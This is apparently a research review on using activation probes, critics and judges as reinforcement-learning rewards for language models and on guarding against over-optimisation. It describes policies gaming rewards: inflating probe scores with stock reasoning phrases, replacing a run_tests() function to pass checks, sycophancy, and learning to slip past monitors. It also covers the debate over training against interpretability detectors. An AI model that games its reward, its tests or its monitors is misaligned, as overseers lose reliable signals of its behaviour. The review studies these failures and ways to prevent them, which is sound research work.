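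By update 250 of that run, the model was stating its conclusion an average of 68 times per answer, up from about twice at the start. Accuracy on the training problems had fallen only from 53% to 50% since the best checkpoint, so the damage was clear only on a separate test set.

The threshold helped because scoring above it earned no extra reward. A threshold may also help with probes, whose continuous scores otherwise always leave room for more reward. However, it can give every rollout in a group the same reward, which would leave GRPO without a learning signal. RFPO avoids this by comparing each reward with the critic's prediction.

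RFPO also had two advantages that the process reward models lacked. Its policy already solved about half of the training problems, which left plenty of correct answers to reinforce, and its critic had been trained on that policy's own earlier output. A linear probe could share both advantages, but it would have far less capacity. Li and colleagues trained all four billion of the critic's weights on 563,000 labels, while Xie and colleagues' best reward probe had about 2,000 weights and was trained on 500 labelled answers.

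Even this critic failed when the policy's answers stopped resembling the critic's training data. In one run, Li and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which left fewer than 1% of them finished. Accuracy under that limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy with room to finish fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. Testing the critic on stored text would not have revealed the problem. When they cut existing long answers to 1,024 tokens, 88% of those the critic scored above the threshold came from correct solutions, compared with 21% for answers the policy wrote under the limit.

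## A correctness probe that was over-optimised

In a Stanford course project from June 2026, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a policy on Countdown with a linear probe as the only source of reward. The probe had about 900 weights, compared with four billion in Li and colleagues' critic, and the policy learned to exploit it within 100 updates. A verifier checked the answers throughout, so the study gives an unusually full picture of over-optimisation.

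### The puzzles and the probe

Each Countdown problem has three or four numbers and a target, and the equation must use every number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reasons in text before writing its answer. The verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no readable answer.

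Yeung and Ramaswamy worked with two checkpoints of this model. The early checkpoint had only learned to imitate worked solutions, and solved 28.6% of 50 test problems. The verifier-trained checkpoint had received 100 further updates with the verifier as its reward, and solved 53.5%. All the training used RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO:

advantage = score − average score of the other rollouts for the same prompt

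Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so nearly equal scores lead to small updates.

They fitted the probe to rollouts from the verifier-trained checkpoint, with the verifier's verdicts as labels. It reads one layer's activations at the marker that ends the reasoning, just before the answer, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. On 406 problems that the policy had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.98. Part of that comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help RLOO. Among rollouts for the same problem, the average AUROC was still 0.927.

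The probe was useful for choosing among finished rollouts. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling only until a rollout scored above 0.95 did about as well (67.5%) with an average of 6.3 rollouts. When the model answered only the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were correct. Results were similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.974 and picking the highest-scoring of 16 raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points.

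Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model's activations still represented the right answer while it wrote a wrong one. During evaluation the model often wrote several answers in a row, and in 490 rollouts the first was right and the last was wrong. A second probe, read at the start of each answer, scored the first answers 0.856 on average and the last 0.154. The activations had changed along with the answer, so this test found no sign that they still represented the correct one.

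### Two runs with the probe as the only reward

They then trained two policies for 100 updates each, using the probe's score as the reward. One started from the verifier-trained checkpoint and the other from the early checkpoint. They logged the verifier's results but did not use them in training.

| Update | Verifier-trained start: probe | Verifier-trained start: accuracy | Early start: probe | Early start: accuracy |
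|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In the first run, the probe's score stayed close to accuracy for about 30 updates, then rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell to 0.32. Accuracy rose by only one point before it began to fall, so the policy gained almost nothing from the probe even during the early updates, when Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the two as tracking each other. It may have had little left to gain, since it had already trained on the verifier. A matching run with 100 more updates on the verifier would have shown how much improvement was still possible.

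In the second run, the probe's score diverged from the policy's accuracy immediately. The probe had been trained on rollouts from a more advanced policy, and it overrated the early checkpoint from the start, scoring it 0.471 when its accuracy was 0.298. By update 60 the reward was close to its maximum, but the policy kept changing. Its KL divergence grew from 0.29 to 0.54 by the end of the run, and accuracy fell further.

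The contrast suggests that a probe remains useful as a reward for longer when it is trained on examples from the policy it will reward. This is consistent with the relative stability of Li and colleagues' critic, but the comparison here rests on only one run from each starting point.

### Why the reported drops differ

Yeung and Ramaswamy's summary gives the losses as 25 points for the first run and 22 for the second. These figures come from different measures, so they aren't comparable:

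| Run | Measure | Start | End | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-trained start | Training log | 57.2% | 32.1% | 25 points |
| Verifier-trained start | First answer, after training | 55.0% | 23.6% | 31 points |
| Early start | Training log | 29.8% | 16.6% | 13 points |
| Early start | First answer, after training | 29.0% | 7.3% | 22 points |

The separate evaluation after training is the better measure of the damage, and by that measure the losses were 31 and 22 points.

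The verifier's partial credit probably explains why the decline looks milder in the log. If the log averages the verifier's scores, each readable wrong answer counts as 0.1. Assuming all the wrong answers were readable, a final average of 0.166 would then mean that 7.3% of answers were correct, and 0.321 would mean 24.6%. Both are close to the results of the separate evaluation. When a policy learns to write readable wrong answers, its average score can therefore fall less than its accuracy.

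A fourth figure, 53 points, is the gap between the verifier-trained checkpoint (60.7%) and the final policy of the run that started from the early checkpoint (7.7%), both scored on the last answer in each rollout. It does not measure a loss during training.

### Stock phrases in every rollout

To find out what the policy had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock reasoning language, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps, and claims to have verified the result. They compared the counts in 8,000 rollouts from the verifier-trained checkpoint with those in 8,000 rollouts from the final policy of the run that started from the early checkpoint.

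| | Verifier-trained checkpoint | Policy trained on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of kinds present | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Rollouts with at least three kinds | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong rollouts with at least three kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between count and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In the rollouts used to fit the probe, such language was a fair sign of success, because a model that has found a working equation tends to write that it has. The policy learned to use the same language whether or not it had found one. Given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, it first wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. On another problem with a target of 25, it used every number correctly but wrote an equation that equals 84.

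The style probably comes from the worked solutions that the model first imitated. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes how researchers made this kind of data by prompting Claude to solve Countdown puzzles while displaying habits such as backtracking and checking its work. A policy trained on these solutions could produce the language of careful reasoning from the start, and only needed to use it more often.

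The fall in the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A feature that appears in almost every rollout can't distinguish right rollouts from wrong ones, so its correlation would tend to fall whatever caused it to spread. The stronger evidence is that every wrong rollout contained at least three kinds of stock language while the average probe score was 0.99. But Yeung and Ramaswamy did not remove the phrases and rescore the rollouts, as Tiwari and colleagues did after rephrasing solutions, so we don't know how much of the reward came from style.

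This analysis also covers only one of the two runs. Yeung and Ramaswamy say the other policy learned instead to ramble and give many answers, but their appendix makes this doubtful. The program that generated training rollouts stopped each one after its first answer, so the probe could not have rewarded later answers. They trace the extra answers to a mismatch in the evaluation software over which token ends a text.

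The position of the probe made exploitation easier. The probe was applied at the end of the reasoning, so the reward was fixed before the policy began its answer. The policy got no extra reward for writing a correct equation, or even for copying one it had found while reasoning. If the probe had been applied at the end of the answer, the equation would at least have been in the preceding text.

Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to solutions rewritten in neutral prose, or to a set in which right and wrong answers use the same style, but they tested neither idea. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar repair for lie detectors, and it worked on stored text, but a policy might still find another cue to exploit.

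### Misleading text or changed activations

The Countdown experiment was not a clean test of a frozen backbone, because each round used a new copy of the policy as the backbone. The activations could therefore change along with the text. The stock phrases show that the text changed, but the probe may also have begun to misread the activations. Running the final policy's text through the original model would have separated these two effects. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) did this for a different task.

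Yeung and Ramaswamy's evidence that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model is their steering test, which compared adding a vector along the probe's weights with adding a random one. The table gives the accuracies before and after the first run, along with those for the control direction, which was almost at right angles to the probe's. Each cell gives accuracy with the chosen vector, then with the random one:

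| Size of vector | Probe direction, before | Probe direction, after | Control direction, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% / 63.9% | 25.3% / 21.1% | 28.4% / 29.9% |
| 1 | 59.8% / 57.7% | 25.3% / 17.0% | 24.2% / 25.8% |
| 2 | 51.5% / 54.6% | 17.5% / 22.7% | 29.4% / 29.4% |

Sizes are multiples of the average activation vector length. The conclusion that the probe's direction came to control accuracy is based on its 8-point lead at size 1 after training.

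The results for the two random vectors undermine this conclusion. At size 1, accuracy was 17.0% with one and 25.8% with the other, although both tests used the same policy. The probe's direction gave 25.3%, so it had no advantage over the second random vector. With about 100 puzzles per condition, the difference between two accuracies near 20% has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so a lead of 8 points could easily be due to chance. A convincing test would need many random vectors and more puzzles.

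They attribute the collapse to the policy having "gradient access" to the probe, and rank their designs by how much access each one allows, but no gradient passed through the probe in any of them. RLOO, like GRPO, uses the reward only as a number that sets the advantage, as the course specification (Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*) shows. The designs differ in whether a rollout can raise its own advantage by scoring higher on the probe.

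The policy over-optimised the probe even though the probe was already detached. Without the correction, a developer might think that blocking the gradient would have prevented the collapse. The result supports the claim by critics of detached probes that a reward without a gradient can still teach a policy to get past a probe, but not the stronger claim that the policy learned to disguise its activations.

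### Conditions that favoured the collapse

The KL penalty was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so if it was applied to the logged KL values, even the largest divergence, 0.54, reduced the reward by only about 0.0005, while the probe reward could reach 1. A stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse, but it would also have slowed any real improvement.

No other part of the reward could penalise an answer with good style and bad arithmetic. In RLFR, a judge model checked each intervention for legibility and substance alongside the probe. But adding a judge does not reliably solve this problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because a 72-billion-parameter judge accepted stock openings such as "Solution" as correct answers, even though it had the reference answer to compare them with.

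Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the probe as a reward on only one small model, one kind of puzzle and one algorithm. They did not repeat these runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A larger model might find honest improvements or exploits more easily. The short length of the runs matters less here than in the successful experiments, because the failure appeared within 100 updates, but we don't know whether accuracy would have fallen further in longer runs.

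### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed three safer roles for the probe. All three need a verifier during training, so none of them can replace a missing verifier.

The first multiplies the two scores:

reward = verifier × probe

A wrong answer can receive a reward of at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which bonuses for good reasoning habits raised the reward while accuracy fell, and it recommends a similar remedy, which is to give the bonuses only for correct answers.

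After 100 updates from the early checkpoint, the policy trained on the product got 61.1% of its first answers right, compared with 58.3% for the policy trained on the verifier alone. Its lead on last answers was one percentage point. There was no collapse, which is a more useful result than the gains in accuracy.

The gain of 2.8 points is not statistically significant. Yeung and Ramaswamy report p < 0.001 when they treat all 8,000 rollouts as independent, but these were 16 attempts at each of 500 problems. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pooling repeated answers gives the wrong standard error, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. He recommends averaging the attempts at each question, then comparing the two models question by question. Yeung and Ramaswamy's more cautious analysis used one rollout per problem and gave p ≈ 0.18,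 which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.37. Their analysis discards most of the data, so Miller's method might have given a clearer answer.

Differences between training runs also add uncertainty. Another team on the course trained the same base model with almost the same settings and a verifier reward, starting from its own early checkpoint. According to *cs224r-default-project-rloo* on Hugging Face, that model was correct on 61.4% of its attempts at the 50 test problems, compared with 53.5% for Yeung and Ramaswamy's. The sampling settings may have differed, but an eight-point gap makes a 2.8-point gain from a single run hard to interpret.

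The protection that multiplying provides also depends partly on the algorithm. Suppose all four rollouts for a hard problem are readable but wrong, and the probe scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. RLOO gives the first two an advantage of only +0.05. GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and give them +1, the same advantage that correct rollouts get when two of four are correct and the other two get a reward of 0. The policy could then learn the style that the probe scores highly from problems it can't solve. Setting the reward for every wrong answer to 0 would prevent this.

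The probe's second role is to select rollouts. The policy generated eight rollouts for each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update. The verifier still supplied their rewards, so a wrong rollout that the probe overrates is likely to stay in the selection, where the verifier can give it a low reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, 1.5 points above the run with the verifier alone, but this gain was not significant either.

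Yeung and Ramaswamy put more weight on the fall in the average number of answers per rollout, from 1.83 to 0.91, which they interpret as the model learning to commit early and get it right. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer. If this run used the training sampler described in their appendix, the probe was also never used to choose between rollouts with one answer and rollouts with several.

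In the third role, the probe supplies the baseline that RLOO subtracts from the verifier's reward. Instead of the other rollouts' actual rewards, the algorithm uses their probe scores:

advantage = verifier reward − average probe score of the other rollouts

A rollout's own probe score doesn't affect its advantage, so the policy gains nothing by raising that score. Yeung and Ramaswamy implemented this method but did not test it, and they claim only that it is safe in theory. It may bring little benefit in their setting, because the verifier has already scored the other rollouts and a probe that predicts those scores almost perfectly gives nearly the same numbers.

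*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests a related design. It samples two rollouts per prompt, uses a linear probe on each to predict the baseline for the other, and refits the probe throughout training. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, the design beat ordinary RLOO with two rollouts by 1.68 points on one model and 1.60 on another.

The algorithm must take the baseline from the other rollout, because if it subtracts a rollout's own predicted score, the policy can increase its advantage by writing text that the probe rates as likely to fail. A version with this flaw averaged 40.7% on seven sets of maths problems, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

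## Limits, independent checks and refitting

Multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's prevented the collapse on Countdown, but developers who want a probe as their reward usually have no verifier. They can still limit how far training moves the policy, combine the probe with other signals, or refit the probe as the policy changes.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty of strength β changes what training maximises from the average reward to

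average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

With enough training, the best policy under this objective writes each text y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing the text y, and R(y) is the text's score. A probe's score lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty limits how much training can favour one text over another. At β = 0.1, training can change the odds between two texts by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, the strength used in the Countdown runs, the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to have any effect in practice.

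Suppose that 70% of the starting model's answers are wrong and score 0.2, and nearly 30% are right and score 0.6. One answer in 10,000 is an exploit, a bad answer that the probe scores at 1. The fully trained policy would then write:

| β | Right answers | Wrong answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 75.9% | 24.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 50.1% | 0.04% | 49.8% |
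| 0.02 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

A β of about 0.1 works well here, but halving it lets the exploit take over half of the output. The probe's scores can't be used to choose β, because the average score keeps rising as β falls.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both the benefit and the cost of a KL penalty. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school maths problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a small judge model scored them. The starting models solved 3.0% and 37.5% of the test problems. After training, they solved:

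| Limit on training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge as the reward, the KL penalty prevented the near-total collapse of the larger policy. With the program as the reward, it lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. The penalty applies equally to every departure from the starting model, so it slows real learning along with exploitation. A probe is probably more like the judge than the program, so the penalty is likely worth using in most runs despite the slower learning.

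### Stopping early

A developer can also save checkpoints, test each one on a measure that training doesn't use, and keep the best. If the success rate is near 50%, each checkpoint needs about 800 graded answers for a five-point drop to equal two standard errors. Xie and colleagues paid half a cent per answer for grading with GPT-4o, and at that price each test would cost about $4. Giving every checkpoint the same questions would reduce the number of answers needed.

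Early stopping limits the damage but can't create an improvement. In the first Countdown run, it would have prevented a collapse and gained about one point. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and stopped each run according to its win rate during training. With early stopping alone, the 0.5B policy finished at its starting win rate of 12.8%. Adding a KL penalty raised this to 16.9%. For a 3B policy, the win rate was 44.2% without the penalty and 52.8% with it.

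The final score should come from questions that were not used to choose the checkpoint, to avoid the selection bias in Kim and colleagues' results.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues' own remedy rests on the idea that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. A judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with one particular kind of formatting, for instance, and low marks to nearly the same answer without it. Good answers should keep their high scores when small details change. They therefore maximise

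average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient is large where a small change in the policy's weights would change the average reward a lot, so the second term steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate this term's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes it again on the same rollouts. In one set of runs, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Since generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds, each training step became only about 1% longer.

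The method beat the KL penalty in every column of the table above, and the 3B policy in the instruction-following experiment reached 59.2%. Ackermann and colleagues also saw the gradient grow as a policy began to exploit the judge. A developer could therefore log the gradient's length to get a warning without needing labels.

This may not carry over to a linear probe. The theory assumes smoothly varying actions, which text doesn't have, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A probe that passes its sum through σ has such regions. For example, when the sum rises from 5 to 6, the score rises only from 0.993 to 0.998. If all the rollouts score in that range, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation computes almost no gradient, whether or not the answers are good. Xie and colleagues' 8B probe would have looked flat because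 it scored nearly everything at 1. Using the raw sum as the reward avoids this problem but removes the upper limit on the score.

### A probe as a penalty beside another reward

A probe can be used to detect one kind of failure instead of supplying the whole reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark in which a four-billion-parameter Qwen model solves programming problems. A function, run_tests(), checks each solution, but a loophole lets the model replace that function with its own. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 updates without a countermeasure, it succeeded in 79%.

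Their probe was a logistic classifier fitted on the base model's activations to recognise such exploits. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on stored answers, and they set its threshold to flag 5% of honest ones. They used it as a penalty, subtracting 3 points from flagged answers, and for screening, leaving flagged answers out of the update. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5.

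With the penalty, none of the three runs learned to exploit the loophole, and none contained more than three successful exploits. With screening, one of three runs learned it. Replacing the probe with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge gave worse results. Two of the three screening runs failed, and the policies learned less programming with both the penalty and screening.

The probe classified 80% of rollouts correctly during the penalty runs, yet it outperformed an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy, which let one of three runs fail. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of the exploit. A simpler explanation is that accuracy is the wrong measure here. The penalty runs contained almost no exploits, so 80% accuracy means that the probe wrongly flagged about 20% of honest answers. It barely measures how many exploits the probe would catch. The artificial monitor flipped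 10% of the correct labels at random, so it missed about one exploit in ten.

Those misses matter because of how the points add up. If the monitor catches a share q of exploits, the average reward for an exploit is

0.5 + 3 − 3q

If the monitor catches 90% of exploits (q = 0.9), an exploit earns 0.8 on average, while an honest wrong answer earns 0.5. A model that can't solve a problem therefore still gains by cheating. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the exploit's average reward to −0.1. To make cheating worse than an honest wrong answer, the penalty has to exceed the reward for passing divided by q. But a larger penalty also applies to honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags, which makes the task harder to learn.

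Screening fails differently. In the run that failed, the probe came to flag more than half of the rollouts, so the few exploits it missed made up a large share of the remaining rollouts, and the policy learned from them. However, at equal monitor accuracy, screening preserved about two points more programming ability than the penalty.

The probe runs took about 3.5 hours on five processors, compared with 3 hours on four for the ordinary runs. They used 46% more processor time, mostly because a separate worker collected the activations. Wong and colleagues expect that collecting them during generation would take much less processor time. The result is encouraging for fixed probes, but the main reward still came from the tests, and the probe only had to detect a loophole the researchers already knew about. Its training examples came from models that had already learned to exploit that loophole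 and two similar ones.

### Several probes

Averaging several linear probes on the same activations adds less than one might expect. If the score is the raw sum, the average of the probes is simply another linear probe, with the average of their weights:

((w₁ · h + b₁) + (w₂ · h + b₂)) / 2 = ((w₁ + w₂)/2) · h + (b₁ + b₂)/2

Averaging the scores of several linear probes smooths out chance differences in fitting but leaves the policy with a single direction to exploit. Using the lowest score means the policy must score well on every probe. If each of three probes had a 20% chance of overrating a given exploit, and their errors were independent, all three would overrate it only 0.8% of the time. But probes fitted to the same labels tend to share confounds, and if their errors on this exploit coincided completely, all three would overrate it 20% of the time. Varying the layers, backbones and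 graders should help more than adding probes of the same kind.

Experiments with full reward models also suggest that ensembles help only partly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the average score of several reward models. Training increased sycophancy by 53% less than it did with a single reward model, and cheating on coding tasks by 31% less. They attribute the weakness of a related method, which looks for disagreement between reward models, to biases that the models share from their training data.

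### Sending some cases to a judge

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a better, more expensive judge for hard ones. If the probe costs c per score, the judge costs j, and the developer sends a share u of the outputs to the judge, the average cost per output is c + u × j. RLFR gives prices of 0.04 cents for its probes and 3.5 cents for a search by Gemini. At those prices, sending 10% of outputs to Gemini would cost an average of 0.39 cents per output, about a ninth of the cost of sending them all.

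The usual rule is to send the judge the answers the probe is least certain about, say those scored between 0.3 and 0.7. This makes sense for sorting a fixed set of answers, but it is a poor defence against over-optimisation because an over-optimised policy writes answers that the probe scores confidently. In Xie and colleagues' 8B run, this rule would have sent none of the final sampled rollouts to the judge.

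Referring outputs at random avoids this problem. A standard correction from survey statistics can then make the reward equal to the judge's score on average. With probability q, the developer obtains the judge's score, J, and uses

reward = p + (J − p) / q

and otherwise uses the probe's score, p. Suppose that the probe gives an exploit 0.95, the judge would give it 0.05, and q is 0.1. Nine times out of ten the policy earns 0.95, and once it earns −8.05, for an average of 0.05. The exploit no longer pays, although the judge sees only a tenth of the outputs.

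This method adds noise, which becomes severe when the probe's and judge's scores differ greatly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, or limiting extreme rewards would also make the average inexact. The policy could still exploit the judge's mistakes. None of the probe experiments described so far tested a cascade of either kind, so its practical value is unknown.

### A baseline that can be wrong without changing the goal

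A probe does the least harm when it supplies only the baseline, as in the untested Countdown design. If the baseline b doesn't depend on the rollout, its average effect on the gradient is zero:

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. For example, take a policy that answers a question correctly half the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one parameter sets the log-odds of answering correctly, the update is half the advantage after a correct answer and minus half the advantage after a wrong one:

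| Baseline | Update after a correct answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three baselines push the policy towards correct answers equally on average, but the accurate one does so without noise. An inaccurate probe therefore makes training less efficient but does not reward the wrong behaviour.

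POISE, the method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, uses this property to spread training over more questions. For a fixed total of B rollouts, with m of them per prompt, the variance of the gradient is

(variance within prompts + m × variance between prompts) / B

so fewer rollouts per prompt mean less noise. GRPO needs many rollouts per prompt because it estimates the baseline from their average. With 256 rollouts, eight per prompt covers 32 prompts, while POISE's two per prompt covers 128.

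At an equal compute budget, POISE averaged 58.1% on 17 benchmarks with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 56.8% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. With a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE scored 49.9% and DAPO scored 48.0%. In another comparison, on maths, POISE slightly beat PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy (50.1% against 49.3%).

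POISE refits its probe at every training step, and the probe's predictions remained about equally accurate throughout. Refitting needs no extra labels, because the verifier's reward for one rollout serves as the label for the other. With this refitting, the results don't show how long a fixed probe would remain a useful baseline, though an outdated one would only add noise. Every rollout still needs a true reward, so POISE saves little when obtaining that reward takes most of the resources.

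### Updating the scorer during training

Fresh labels from a judge are the most direct way to keep a scorer accurate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method meant to work without them. R2M keeps most of an eight-billion-parameter reward model frozen but updates its scoring head, the small final layer that produces the score. It also adds an attention layer that takes the policy's current hidden states as input, so that the scorer can follow changes in the policy.

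After each policy update, R2M trains the new layers to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. Another term in the training objective widens the gaps between scores within a group. The method gradually gives more weight to the information from the policy during training.

On a summarisation task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% with the frozen reward model to 81.6%. In chat, it raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.9 to 6.1 percentage points. The policy's hidden states contributed to the improvement. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the uncorrected win rate of a Llama policy fell from 38.2% to 26.4%, below the 30.2% it reached with the frozen reward model. Unfreezing a scorer can also make it worse. Updating only the scoring head, without hidden states, lowered the summarisation win rate to 66.9%.

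R2M's main weakness as a remedy for reward hacking is that it uses no new labels. The scorer is trained on its own rankings of answers, so if it already ranks an exploit above a better answer, the update strengthens that error. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out when the method widens the gaps between scores, but a systematic bias toward an exploit would not. Their best evidence against this concern is that the scorer's accuracy on a test set of existing preferences rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. The gain is substantial, but the test doesn't measure accuracy on the trained policy's own answers, where exploits would appear.

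### Looking for exploits before training

Beigi and colleagues' method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), searches in advance for the mistakes of a frozen reward model. They train a policy, the Hacker, to find answers that the reward model scores too highly, and a small network, the Auditor, to estimate from the reward model's activations whether an answer is genuinely good. They alternate between training the two, and use a store of earlier exploits to keep the Auditor from forgetting them.

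Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the method selects those that outscore the preferred human-ranked answer and move the activations in a different direction from the one that usually separates good answers from bad. This avoids labelling exploits by hand, although Beigi and colleagues did check the good examples against a true measure for each task.

They then freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on

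reward model's score × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine. The Auditor gave genuine answers 0.89 on average and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, those values would leave a genuine answer with 79% of its reward and an exploit with 4%. The results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
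|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA prevented most of the exploitation with almost no loss of helpfulness. The Auditor is a small, nonlinear probe on a frozen backbone, and it stayed fixed while the policy trained. This suggests that the examples used to fit a probe can matter more than whether it stays frozen. Just retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved 79% of ARA's reduction in sycophancy and 64% of its reduction in cheating. A developer could try the same with a linear probe by training a throwaway policy against it, having a judge label the highest-scoring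 answers, and refitting the probe on them.

The Auditor protects only against exploits similar to those the Hacker found. Auditors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and excessive length, but their AUROC fell to 0.55–0.62 when either training or testing involved code. Beigi and colleagues also assume that the final policy will optimize against the Auditor less strongly than the Hacker did, which may not hold in a much longer training run.

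The methods for correcting a scorer have different costs:

| Method | What changes during the final run | New labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting a probe with a judge | The probe | A sample of current rollouts each time | Very little besides the judge |
| R2M | The scoring head and attention layer | None | A small update at every step |
| ARA | Nothing in the scorer | Checks on the good examples | An additional reinforcement learning run beforehand |

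Nearly all of the cost of refitting a linear probe comes from new labels, but they can reveal exploits that no one anticipated. ARA's search makes most sense when a developer plans to reuse the same probe in many runs.

Updating the scorer, like activation drift, makes a rising reward harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues take R2M's higher rewards as a sign that its scores are sensible, but a term that widens the gaps between scores could raise rewards by itself. Scoring saved rollouts from each stage with every version of the scorer would show whether later versions give the same rollouts higher scores.

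### Can a probe used in training still serve as a check?

Probes are also used to inspect finished models, for example to detect deception, and some researchers fear that using them in training will ruin them for this purpose. In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, called training on such signals "the Most Forbidden Technique". In his view, developers should train only on a model's outputs and never on the methods they use to find out how it produced them, because people rely on those methods to notice misbehaviour and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same objection in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*).

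Models trained against internal detectors have sometimes learned to evade them. Even where this hasn't happened, the developer can't confirm it from the detector's readings alone. If a lie detector flags 5% of a model's answers before training and none afterwards, the model may have stopped lying, or the detector may have stopped working.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defends a narrower rule, under which developers may train on one measure of good behaviour, including an internal one, if they hold out other measures that are not closely related to it. This seems more workable, since all training relies on some imperfect measure, but it depends on how independent the held-out measures are. GPT-4o's final grades in Xie and colleagues' experiment would not qualify, because GPT-4o had also labelled the probe's examples. A second probe at another layer, fitted to the same labels, would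 miss many of the same cases as the first.

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the reward-hacking benchmark, objects to treating activations as a special case. Training on a model's answers also optimizes against an imperfect measure, and he sees no reason in principle to accept that but forbid training on activations. He points out that interpretability is a collection of methods, so damage to one linear probe needn't disable a nonlinear probe or a probe for another property. He also doubts that current methods are reliable enough for a safety audit to depend on them. He concludes that researchers should find out how much damage such training does, and leaves open whether developers of frontier models should use it.

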